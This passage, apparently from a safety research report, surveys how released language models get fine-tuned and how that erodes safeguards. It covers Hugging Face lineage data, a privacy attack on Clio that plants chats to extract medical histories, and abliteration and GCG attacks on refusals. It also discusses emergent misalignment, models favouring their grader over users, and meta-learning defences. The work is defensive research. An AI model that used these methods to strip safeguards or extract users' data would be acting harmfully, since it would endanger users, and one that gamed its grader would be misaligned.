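A company could run the same four steps on samples from its customers' training data, but the privacy risk would be greater because one dataset may hold a whole firm's correspondence. Clio's protections are layers of filtering with no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio, using artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. Their attacker knows a few facts about the target and plants conversations designed to be grouped with the target's chat and to influence the summary. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the chats, and was almost never wrong when it claimed a result. The auditing model missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer chats when the total number was large.

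Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described further filtering and limits on access. In August 2026 it opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers in a pilot, and hired outside auditors, who could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover the case where an outside researcher, or someone they know, plants chats and then reads the summaries. Their experiment shows that a company shouldn't promise customers complete confidentiality based on such filters, though it doesn't show that anyone has done this to the live service.

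However, a developer can forecast adaptations from a table of counts, which is less than Clio produces. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to Clio because its output is rich text. Adding random noise to counts, by contrast, is a well-understood way to hide any single customer.

### What public repositories record

When the weights are public, the best evidence is on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Uploaders can tag a model with its parent, its licence and the way they derived it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to build family trees from 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite models, for example, had 146 descendants. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned versions, and only two of the fine-tuned versions had children.

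A few chains reach nearly 40 generations. Excluding merges, the study's counts imply that about 21% of models with a recorded fine-tuning parent (40,922 of 191,072) were fine-tuned from a model that was itself fine-tuned. A developer that tests only one round of fine-tuning therefore misses a substantial part of how people adapt models.

Laufer and colleagues found that two models adapted from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, so people who adapt the same model tend to change it in similar directions, which is encouraging for forecasting. For example, large base models usually list many languages, while models adapted from them list one or a handful, most often English. A forecast for a multilingual model should therefore include plenty of English-only training. However, the comparison covers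 tags and other metadata, and some of the similarity may come from shared upload tools, so it is weaker evidence about the training data.

Derived models also tend to be less well documented than their parents. The model card, the page that describes a model, is on average about twice as long for a parent as for its child, and about 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase that indicates automatically generated text. Documentation is poorest for later generations, which the original developer knows least about.

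The tags themselves have large gaps. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models from January 2025 and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation were empty. They trained classifiers to fill the gaps from each model's tags and its configuration file, the technical description that software needs to load the model. This raised the number of traceable chains from 31,795 to 131,788. Fine-tuning had been heavily under-reported and, with the gaps filled, was the most common pattern, at 57%. Many merges that had seemed isolated were part of longer sequences. The added labels are predictions and some will be wrong, but a forecast based only on what uploaders declare would probably underestimate fine-tuning.

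Upload counts are a poor measure of use, since many models uploaded to Hugging Face are never used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) instead studied downloads, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 in total, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Trained annotators labelled 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. In this group, supervised fine-tuning was the most common kind of derivation, with 21% of downloads, followed by continued pretraining with 16% and quantization with 4%. Models that had gone through two or more rounds of derivation received 7%.

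These shares need adjusting before a language-model developer can use them. They cover image and speech models too, and they average over a period in which quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. Automated software also inflates the figures by downloading old models that nobody then uses. Longpre and colleagues call downloads a proxy, better suited to broad trends than to precise numbers.

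They found that three organisations that repackage other people's models, often by quantizing them, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recently created models. Because refusals survive some quantization formats but not others, a developer could find out which formats these organisations use and test the model in them before release. This would cover many more users than testing formats at random.

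Model repositories provide good evidence about adaptation methods and which models were derived from which, but much weaker evidence about training data and training length. By 2025, only 39% of downloads went to models whose training data was disclosed and available, down from 79% in 2022. A company that adapts a model for its own use also has no reason to upload the result.

### Counting models without safeguards

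Some uploaders advertise that they have removed a model's refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Abliteration disables the part of a model's internals that controls refusal. Heretic is a tool that removes safety training.

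The 6,500 models are about 0.3% of the roughly two million on the site in late 2025, but that share is a poor estimate of the probability of malicious adaptation. The total includes image classifiers and other models that never had refusals to remove, so the share among chat models must be higher. The count may also be too low because uploaders may leave out the tag and Hugging Face takes down some models, as it did in October with one advertised for offensive hacking. The count measures safeguard removal regardless of intent, and some people remove safeguards without a harmful purpose. Heretic's developer told Stokel-Walker that an abliterated model simply answers questions, while other uploaders openly market theirs for cyberattacks.

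The choice of search terms also affects the total. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study of the same phenomenon, used 8,608 repositories scraped from Hugging Face. Totals from different searches can't be compared to see whether the practice is growing, so a developer that wants to measure the trend has to repeat one search with the same terms.

### Surveys and customer reports

Asking people is the only direct way to learn why they adapted a model, and it can reach private projects that leave no public trace. A useful survey would ask which model the respondent started from, what data and method they used, how many training runs they kept, and whether anyone repeated the safety tests afterwards. Only willing people answer, which excludes attackers and probably under-represents small firms without staff to respond. Respondents may also know exactly why the model was adapted but not know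 technical details such as the learning rate.

Published customer accounts have a similar bias. In *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen (2026) reports that the legal AI company Harvey said it built its Harvey Tenet model by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. That identifies the parent model, the field and the general method. But companies announce successes, and a firm whose fine-tuned model began answering dangerous questions would be unlikely to publicize it.

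Investigators with legal powers can learn more. In April 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began studying American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. In their joint report of 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the committees found that such models are already widely used across the economy and that much of this use is "hard to track", because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing its origin.

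The companies' answers show how much adaptation developers do not see. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one helps handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000 for each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one, so neither would have appeared in the developers' sales records. The uses were ordinary, and included customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

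These three well-known technology companies show that large-scale private customisation exists, and that a single adapted model can reach more people than thousands of hobbyists' uploads. We can't estimate percentages from them, because they aren't a representative sample of the economy and the committees chose them to investigate dependence on China, not fine-tuning.

Developers of open models also try to follow this activity. In The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025), Zhipu's head of global operations said the company was tracking a growing number of models derived from its own. The article also reports that users suspected a coding model from the American startup Cognition was based on one of Zhipu's. Zhipu declined to comment. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, the adoption of open models is inherently hard to measure because people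 can run them on their own machines.

### Turning records into a distribution

To forecast from these records, the developer first groups them into types. It can summarize each adaptation's data, method, number of examples and main settings, then cluster the summaries much as Clio clusters conversations. Each type has to include the method and settings because full fine-tuning and LoRA did very different damage with the same data in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A type defined only by the subject of its data would therefore mix safe cases with dangerous ones.

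The sources then have to be combined. Suppose that a share λₛ of all adaptations happens through channel s, such as the developer's own service or private hardware, and that type k makes up a share fₛ(k) of the adaptations in that channel. If the developer reserves a probability u for types it has never seen, then

p(k) = (1 − u) · Σₛ λₛ · fₛ(k)

The shares λₛ are mostly guesswork, and so is fₛ(k) for private hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of adaptations run on the service and 60% elsewhere, and that full fine-tuning makes up 5% of jobs on the service and 30% of public uploads. Leaving u aside, if private users behave like uploaders, the probability of full fine-tuning is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. If everyone outside the service behaves like the service's customers, it is 5%. We can't tell from the available records which forecast is closer. It therefore makes sense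 to carry both forward and check whether they favour different safety training, because the uncertainty matters only if they do.

The developer also has to decide whether to count each adapted model equally or weight it by use. Counting equally gives Airbnb's assistant the same weight as an abandoned upload. Weighting by use, measured by traffic on the developer's service or downloads from a repository, gives the chance that a person who encounters an adapted model encounters one of a given type. This is usually the better basis for expected loss, because models harm people when they are used.

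Harm needs a separate weight. Multiplying each probability by the harm weight h(k) and rescaling gives

q(k) = p(k) · h(k) / Σⱼ p(j) · h(j)

Minimising the average loss under q is the same as minimising the harm-weighted loss, so the developer should divide its training effort according to q. If a malicious failure counts 100 times as much as any other, then with the shares from the earlier worked example, malicious adaptation makes up 50% of q. Half of the training effort would then go to an event with a probability of 1%. The developer should still store p and h separately, because it can use new records to correct p, but h is a judgement about consequences, which counting more jobs will not improve.

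The finished distribution can supply the configurations for methods such as ResAlign, which simulate customisation during training. The records don't show how much damage each type of customisation does.

### How much probability to reserve for the unseen

Some future adaptations will be of types that appear nowhere in the records. Alan Turing found a way to estimate their total probability during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate needs only the number of records, N, and the number of types that appear exactly once, n₁:

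u ≈ n₁ / N

If a service has logged 1,000 jobs and 60 of them are of types that appear only once, then about 6% of future jobs will be of types not in the log, provided that the mix of jobs is stable. Each of those 60 jobs would have been of a new type if it had come after the other 999, so the next job has about a 6% chance of being of a new type.

The estimate has a margin of error. If n₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice, a standard approximation to its standard error is

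√(n₁ · (1 − n₁/N) + 2n₂) / N

With n₂ = 20, this is about one percentage point, so a reasonable range is 4% to 8%. The 6% must come from the probabilities of the types already seen. The simplest method multiplies them all by 0.94. Good's fuller method replaces a count of r with (r + 1) · nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ, which takes more from rare types. A type seen once then counts as 2 × 20/60, or about 0.67 of a job, because its single appearance was partly luck.

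A system that discards small groups for privacy, as Clio does, would remove the types seen only once, which this calculation needs. The estimate would then be zero, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it had seen every type. The developer should count these types before applying the privacy threshold and keep only the total. Adding or removing one job changes that total by at most one, so a little random noise can protect the customer behind the job without making the estimate much less accurate.

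The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides jobs into types. "Insurance letters in Polish" may appear once while "business correspondence" appears 200 times, so merging narrow types into broad ones could cut the estimate from 6% to 1% without making the future any more predictable. A sensible rule is to put two jobs in the same type only if they are likely to affect safety in the same way.

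The developer also can't learn from the estimate what the unseen types are or how much damage they do. Designs A and B in the earlier example had expected losses of 3.6% and 6.7%. If those figures cover only the known types, A's overall loss with a 6% reserve could be between 3.4% and 9.4%. B would have the lower overall loss only if its attack success rate on unseen types were about 49 points below A's. With a 20% reserve, a gap of about 12 points would be enough. A developer that expects many unforeseen adaptations therefore has more reason to give up some performance on the ones it can foresee.

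### What breaks the forecast

The Good-Turing estimate applies only to the next job from the same source. The 6% in the example covers jobs on the developer's own service, not what Airbnb does on its servers or what an attacker does at home. More records from the service would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't cover those other adaptations. The jobs must also be roughly independent. If one customer submits 50 unusual jobs, or hundreds of people follow the same recipe from a popular tutorial, a thousand records contain much less information than a thousand independent jobs would.

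New methods can change the mix of adaptations faster than developers can update their forecasts. According to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, when they outnumbered models whose guardrails people had removed in other ways. The research behind abliteration appeared in 2024. A developer that classified fine-tuning jobs by dataset in 2023 would have had no category for it and could not have anticipated it from the count of singletons, because nobody had yet used the method.

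Honest users, as well as attackers, also respond to the defence. If robust safety training makes a model slow to learn new tasks, honest customers may move from ordinary settings to careless ones by raising the learning rate or training for longer. If a filter rejects a hospital's data because they mention overdoses, the hospital may download an open model and train it where the developer can't see the result. Records from an unprotected model won't include these reactions.

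The Good-Turing figure is therefore best treated as a minimum reserve. It is of little use for malicious adaptation, whatever its size, and a stated budget for the attacker is a better guide.

### Revising the forecast for the next model

A developer can use past data to check whether the mix is stable enough. It builds the distribution from the first six months of records, calculates u, and then measures the share of jobs in the following six months that belong to new types. If u was 6% but 15% of the later jobs belonged to new types, the mix is shifting, and 15% is a better starting point for the next reserve.

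The old forecast still contains information, so the developer should blend it with the new records. One simple rule treats the old forecast as if it were worth α records:

p_new(k) = (α · p_old(k) + nₖ) / (α + N)

Here N is the number of new records, and nₖ is the number of those that are of type k. Suppose the old forecast gave 4-bit quantization a probability of 2%, and 60 of 500 new records are of that type. With α = 200, the new probability is 64/700, or about 9%. With α = 2,000, it is 4%. When habits change as quickly as quantization did between 2023 and 2025, a small α is safer, though it makes the forecast vary more by chance.

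The next model's size and release channel will affect how people adapt it. A much larger model is too expensive for most users to train in full, so LoRA and quantization will probably make up a larger share of adaptations. The typical user's hardware has improved slowly. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A change of release channel matters even more. If the previous model was available only through a hosted service, the service's records are a poor basis for forecasting how people will adapt public weights. Repository data from a similar open model would be a better starting point.

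New evidence also arrives late. In the ten largest families that Laufer and colleagues traced, the number of descendants grew slowly at first, then quickly, then leveled off. The first weeks after a release therefore yield few records, and these come from early adopters who may not resemble later ones. By the time growth levels off, the developer may already have finished the safety training of the next model. The developer should write down its forecast, including the reserve for unseen types, before each release. Otherwise it will be tempted to believe it had expected whatever happened, and it won't learn whether its forecasts are good enough to train on.

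## Predicting which adaptations will damage safety

A rare type of adaptation can be more dangerous than a common one, because each type adds its probability times its damage to the expected loss. Suppose that 40% of adaptations are fine-tuning on customer-service replies, which raises the attack success rate by 1 point, and 3% are fine-tuning on overconfident investment advice, which raises it by 30 points. The replies add 0.4 points to the expected loss and the investment advice adds 0.9, so the rarer type deserves more attention. The developer can use job logs and model repositories to help estimate how common each type is, but not how much it raises the attack success rate.

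The direct way to estimate damage is to fine-tune the model on a sample of each type of data and test the result. This takes a lot of compute because the developer has to repeat it for every method and setting, and again whenever the safety training changes. Several groups have therefore looked for warning signs that can be detected before fine-tuning.

### Forecasts from reading the data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well a forecaster can predict the effects of fine-tuning by reading the dataset. For each question, the forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a failure mode, such as deception or flattery, clearly more common. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

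Each dataset contains 1,000 examples. Ten of them each teach a subtle fault in one field. In the finance set, for example, the assistant predicts exact returns without admitting doubt. GPT-4o wrote these answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that had the fault but would pass a safety review. Six other datasets contain ordinary questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The remaining sixteen come from two public training collections, Dolci and UltraChat, with faulty examples making up between none and half of the data.

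Chen and colleagues measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer out of four, and sampled 20 answers per question. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the plan. A failure "emerged" if its rate passed two tests after fine-tuning. The rise had to be consistent across questions (p < 0.05 on a one-sided Wilcoxon test), and its average had to exceed

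μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in the same model after fine-tuning on the six ordinary datasets. They chose K for each model so that at most about 5% of ordinary runs would pass by accident.

A developer usually has results from older, weaker models and wants to predict those of a new one. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and fitted their forecaster on the other twelve. They also held out nine datasets, so each of the 426 test questions paired an unseen model with an unseen dataset. The failure emerged in 95 of these questions.

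Their forecaster combines four signals:

- the base rate, which is how often this failure mode emerged in the training runs;
- coherence, a score for how deliberately the dataset pushes a model towards this failure;
- breadth, the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode;
- the starting rate, which is how often the model picks the misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

To get the coherence score, GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report with some of the raw data and gives a score from 0 to 100. Breadth is included because training on one narrow fault can make a model misbehave in many unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. Across the datasets, breadth correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged.

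A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96 · base rate + 2.40 · breadth − 0.50 · coherence − 0.19 · starting rate

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, p is 12%. It rises to 48% if breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation higher, and to 71% if the base rate is also one standard deviation higher. Breadth is the largest of the coherence scores, so the two signals nearly duplicate each other, and the forecaster does just as well without coherence. The negative weight on coherence therefore does not mean that deliberate corruption is safer.

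The table compares methods by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecasting method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model predicts its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Frontier models asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open-weight model fine-tuned on the task | 0.682 |
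| Frontier models shown results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well as the regression when given the same signals, but its probabilities were much worse. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression and about 0.17 for answering 22% every time. A developer who wants to multiply probabilities by harm weights therefore needs the regression. But the regression was right only about 70% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of the two outcomes, and its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 when Chen and colleagues held out other random combinations of models and datasets.

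The base rate alone reaches 0.713, which beats every frontier model asked directly. But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode, so a developer can't use it to identify which dataset is dangerous. Within a single failure mode, a forecaster that uses only the base rate and the starting rate has an AUROC of 0.70, which rises to 0.80 when it also reads the data.

### What the forecasts leave out

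Three of the four signals are the same for every model, and the starting rate adds little. Chen and colleagues therefore say their system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. This helps a developer decide which types of data to worry about, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two versions of the safety training, because the forecasts for both would be nearly the same.

The definition of emergence also leaves out the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does. A dataset passes the second test only if it weakens the model more than astronomy questions would, however much damage those questions do. This makes sense for finding unusually bad data, but a low forecast does not mean that the adapted model will be safe.

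The evidence is narrow in other ways. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and they used LoRA for the open-weight models. Only one of the 16 failure modes is compliance with dangerous requests, which is the behaviour that an attack success rate measures. For some models, providers' content filters blocked the questions that test for it.

Multiple-choice answers may also not predict well what a model does in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 UltraChat examples, then fine-tuned four models on the rest. All four chose fewer misaligned answers than when trained on the full set, but for three of them the improvement was less than 0.3 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, removing 244 examples at random worked better.

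They also examined GPT-4.1 with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model converses with the target and another rates how worrying the target's behaviour is from 1 to 10. Over 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns, fine-tuning raised the average rating by 0.13 with the full data and 0.09 with the filtered data, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When they mixed in 10% flattering business advice, the filter had more to remove, and it cut misaligned multiple-choice answers by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

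### Risk scores for single examples

Reading a training example may not be enough to tell how it will change a model's weights. In the *Safety Offset Learning* experiments, Wang and colleagues found that training on harmless data can cause a general shift from refusing to complying. Several methods from 2026 try to detect such effects using an example's gradient, which shows how one training step on that example would change the weights.

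In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each ordinary example a risk score. They first train the model twice, once on unsafe answers and once on safety preferences, and subtract the original weights from each result to get a danger direction and a safety direction. They then compute the small weight update that each example would cause. For each part of the network, they scale the update to length one, measure how far it points in the danger direction and subtract how far it points in the safety direction. The risk score is the sum over all parts.

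The score has a natural interpretation. Let ℓ(z, θ) be the training loss on example z, and let θ′ be the weights after one step on z from θ with learning rate η. For a target model θ_T, a first-order approximation gives

(θ′ − θ) · (θ_T − θ) ≈ η · [ℓ(z, θ) − ℓ(z, θ_T)]

The left side is large when the step moves towards the target, and the right side is large when the target model assigns the example's answer a higher probability than the original model does. A high-risk example is therefore roughly one whose answer is more probable under the unsafe model than under the safe one, even if the answer is harmless. With the scaling, the two sides are no longer exactly equal, but without it short answers get high scores whether or not they do more damage.

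To test the scores, Wang and colleagues used them to rank examples from Alpaca and Dolly, took five groups of 1,000 ranging from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group with LoRA. For Llama-3.1-8B and Dolly, the attack success rates from the highest-risk group to the lowest were 79.8%, 57.3%, 37.5%, 5.3% and 4.7%. The rate fell at every step in ten of the twelve tests, which covered three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. Models fine-tuned on the lowest-risk groups had rates between 0% and 14%.

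The rankings also transferred between models. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model separated risky from safe data for a 32-billion-parameter one, with attack success falling from 28.9% to 2.0% across the five groups. A developer could therefore use a small model to score data for a larger one. Scores from Qwen worked less well for Llama, where even the lowest-risk group produced an attack success rate of 28%.

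In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made gradient scoring fast enough for very large collections by using only the last four blocks of a small model and compressing the results. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They then removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers.

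GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request, succeeded 37.0% of the time against a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the data filtered by gradient scores, compared with 47.7% for the same model trained on all the data. When a language model chose what to remove by reading the text, the success rate barely fell, to 47.3%. Gradient scores evidently capture something that content filters miss, but most of the vulnerability remained.

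Removing more data did not help. In a small Llama model, removing 20% of the data lowered attack success from 38.0% to 30.3%, but attack success was 39.0% when 40% was removed. This may be because the filter also deletes useful safety examples. It removed 39% of the examples from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests within Tulu 3, and at least one of the removed examples was a plain refusal. Two examples may have similar gradients partly because they share a subject, even when one answer refuses and the other complies.

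Reddy and colleagues also tried to trace emergent misalignment to its source. They took models already misaligned by training on insecure code and compared the gradients of secure and insecure code with those of the models' own harmful answers. Gradient similarity distinguished insecure from secure code with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Because the models were already misaligned, this comparison helps explain the damage but does not predict it.

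### Why harmless tasks can move a model in unsafe directions

It is not obvious why training on a harmless task should affect refusals. Experiments suggest that a model's safety depends heavily on relatively few directions among its billions of weights, and a random change to the weights would barely move the model along them. On average, a random direction in n dimensions has only d/n of its squared length inside any given d-dimensional subspace. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is about one part in eight million.

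Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this reassurance fails because fine-tuning doesn't follow a fixed, random direction. They define the safety loss as the fall in the log-probability of ideal answers. For a small weight change Δθ, it is approximately

½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's answers respond to a small change in each direction. A few directions with large values in F form the sensitive subspace.

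Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start. After training for a short time t, the weights have changed by

−t · g + (t²/2) · (∇g)g + smaller terms

The first term is the initial direction, which may lie almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace. The second comes from the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, which turns the path as the weights move. If the path turns towards the sensitive subspace, movement there grows with t². Safety loss grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. A method that checks only the first step would miss this damage.

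The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The original model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers for each safety skill. Springer and colleagues say that weaker local conditions would do.
- F has a few large values, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
- The first gradient has at most a tiny component, ε, in the sensitive subspace.
- The turning effect inside that subspace, weighted by F, is at least some positive amount γ.
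- The functions involved are smooth, and training follows a continuous path for a short time.

Springer and colleagues call the second, third and fourth assumptions together the Alignment Instability Condition. They describe damage as inevitable under this condition, but that does not show that a particular dataset meets it. The lower bound on sensitive movement is (γ/2)t² − εt, minus smaller terms, so it guarantees movement only when t exceeds about 2ε/γ. The approximation for safety loss also has an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is very small. The fourth-power law therefore applies only where these errors are negligible.

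Springer and colleagues confirmed that F has a few dominant directions, but they did not measure γ because it required too much computation. Instead, they computed an overlap score, which is roughly ΔθᵀFΔθ for the actual weight change. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. After full fine-tuning, the score generally separated harmful from harmless data, but it failed to flag a set of 100 Alpaca examples that another method had identified as risky. Fine-tuning on that set raised the Llama model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5. After LoRA fine-tuning, the score had no clear relation to harm. Computing the score also requires the weight change from a finished training run, so developers can use it to detect risk before safety testing but not before fine-tuning.

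Guo and colleagues also found that safety depends on a few directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Extra refusal training made the model look sturdier, reducing the largest values in F by about a factor of 100 in most layers. But after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest value in the final layer's output matrix was 11.2 times higher for safety and only 1.2 times higher for science questions. A developer who measured F just before release would have missed this weak point because it appeared during fine-tuning.

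### The least risky examples still do damage

If safety fails because some examples conflict with it, leaving those examples out should protect the model. Guo and colleagues tested this with two published methods that rank Alpaca examples by their gradients. They fully fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 examples that each method rated least likely to harm safety. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

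| Version of the model | 100 random examples | Least risky 100, first method | Least risky 100, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| +256 refusals | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| +10,000 refusals | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Every set of supposedly safe examples left attack success above 52%, up from 6.2% in the released model. Random examples raised the rate by 70 points and the best selection raised it by 46.5, so the best selection avoided about a third of the damage. In the version with the most refusal training, examples chosen by the second method did more damage than random ones.

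Wang and colleagues' lowest-risk data led to rates of 0% to 14%, which seems to contradict these results, but they used LoRA. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, even 100 random examples did the released Llama no harm under LoRA. Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning was severe enough to damage general knowledge too. Wang and colleagues used a tenth of that learning rate when they fully fine-tuned a Qwen model, and attack success ranged only from 2.6% for the lowest-risk data to 10.7% for the highest. The two teams also used different scores and test questions, so a better score might have been more effective under the harsher settings.

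Most likely, the training method and settings largely determine how far the model drifts, and the data increase or reduce the resulting damage. The choice of data can decide whether the model still refuses harmful requests after gentle training. When training is aggressive, ordinary drift causes most of the damage by itself, and no data selection that Guo and colleagues tried prevented it.

A developer should therefore estimate the two effects separately. A few trial runs on harmless data, for each common method and range of settings, will show how much ordinary drift the candidate model can tolerate. The developer can then use forecasts and risk scores to identify types of data that are likely to do more damage and should have their own trial runs. A company that hosts fine-tuning can also use the scores to screen uploads, but it still has to test the adapted model even when the scores are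 low. Someone who publishes the weights can't screen the data others use, and attackers can use the same scores to find the harmless-looking data that does the most damage.

### Later reinforcement learning

All of these methods need a dataset with fixed answers, which reinforcement learning lacks. Before the run, a forecaster has only the tasks and the reward rule. The rule clearly matters, since Cho and colleagues found no average rise in harmful responses when a program checked the answers, while OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding compliance. There is little evidence for estimating how a customer's reward that falls between those cases would affect a model's safeguards.

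Reinforcement learning might also change a model's behaviour well beyond the training tasks. After a long run, a model could learn to favour whatever scores well with its grader over what its users want, and training on many kinds of task might spread that habit further than training on one. Developers can't yet estimate how likely either effect is or how much damage it would do.

For now, the developer has to rely on trial runs. They could train one copy of the candidate model on a single task and another on a wide mix of tasks, then compare safety tests from before and after each run to see how much the variety of tasks affects that model's safety.

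Chen and colleagues suggest making forecasts from early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A company that hosts reinforcement learning could then stop a run early if it was forecast to damage safety. They have not tested this, and it would not help a developer who has already published the weights.

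## Training against simulated attacks

A trial run measures how much safety a candidate model loses under one adaptation, but it doesn't change the model. A developer can use such runs to improve the model by making them part of safety training. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy, examines how it fails, and adjusts the original so that the next copy fails less. The best-known methods of this kind simulate malicious fine-tuning, so they target the worst case within an attacker's budget.

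### Inner and outer loops

The technique comes from meta-learning, which trains a model's starting weights based on how the model performs after simulated further training. Researchers first used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a model could learn a new task in a few steps. A defender instead looks for starting weights from which an attacker makes little progress on harmful tasks.

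Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop copies the current weights θ and runs K steps of simulated fine-tuning on the copy, each of which lowers the attacker's loss ℓ:

θ₀ = θ, and then θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇ℓ(θₜ)

The outer loop scores the attacked weights θ_K with a penalty R, which is high when the attack has succeeded. It changes θ to reduce that penalty, discards the attacked copy and starts again from the new θ. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and wrote this family as one objective:

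L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ_K)

L_align is an ordinary training loss that keeps the released model safe and useful, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The methods differ mainly in how they simulate the attack and which R they use.

### The first-order shortcut

To update θ, the outer loop needs to know how a small change in the starting weights would alter the penalty at the end of the attack. Each inner step depends on the one before, so the chain rule gives a long product:

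gradient = J₀ · J₁ · … · J_{K−1} · ∇R(θ_K), where Jₜ = I − α∇²ℓ(θₜ)

The matrix ∇²ℓ, called the Hessian, describes how the attacker's gradient changes as the weights change. For a model with 8 billion weights, it has 64 billion billion entries. Software can multiply a vector by this matrix without writing the matrix out, but storing the required record of all K steps takes a great deal of memory.

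The first-order shortcut replaces every Jₜ with the identity matrix I, leaving only ∇R(θ_K). The developer works out which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies the same change to the original.

This shortcut is accurate when the attack takes few steps and each one is small. For example, if a model has a single weight and each attack step moves it 1% of the remaining distance to a fixed target, shifting the starting point by one unit shifts the end point by 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53 units, after 64 steps, and by about 0.007 units after 500. The shortcut assumes a shift of one unit in both cases. With billions of weights, the shift is scaled by different amounts in different directions, so the shortcut gets both the size and the direction of the update wrong.

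The example also shows that on a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, a long attack ends in the same place wherever it starts, so no choice of starting weights can prevent it. Training against simulated attacks can give lasting protection only if the attacker's loss has plateaus or dips where fine-tuning gets stuck.

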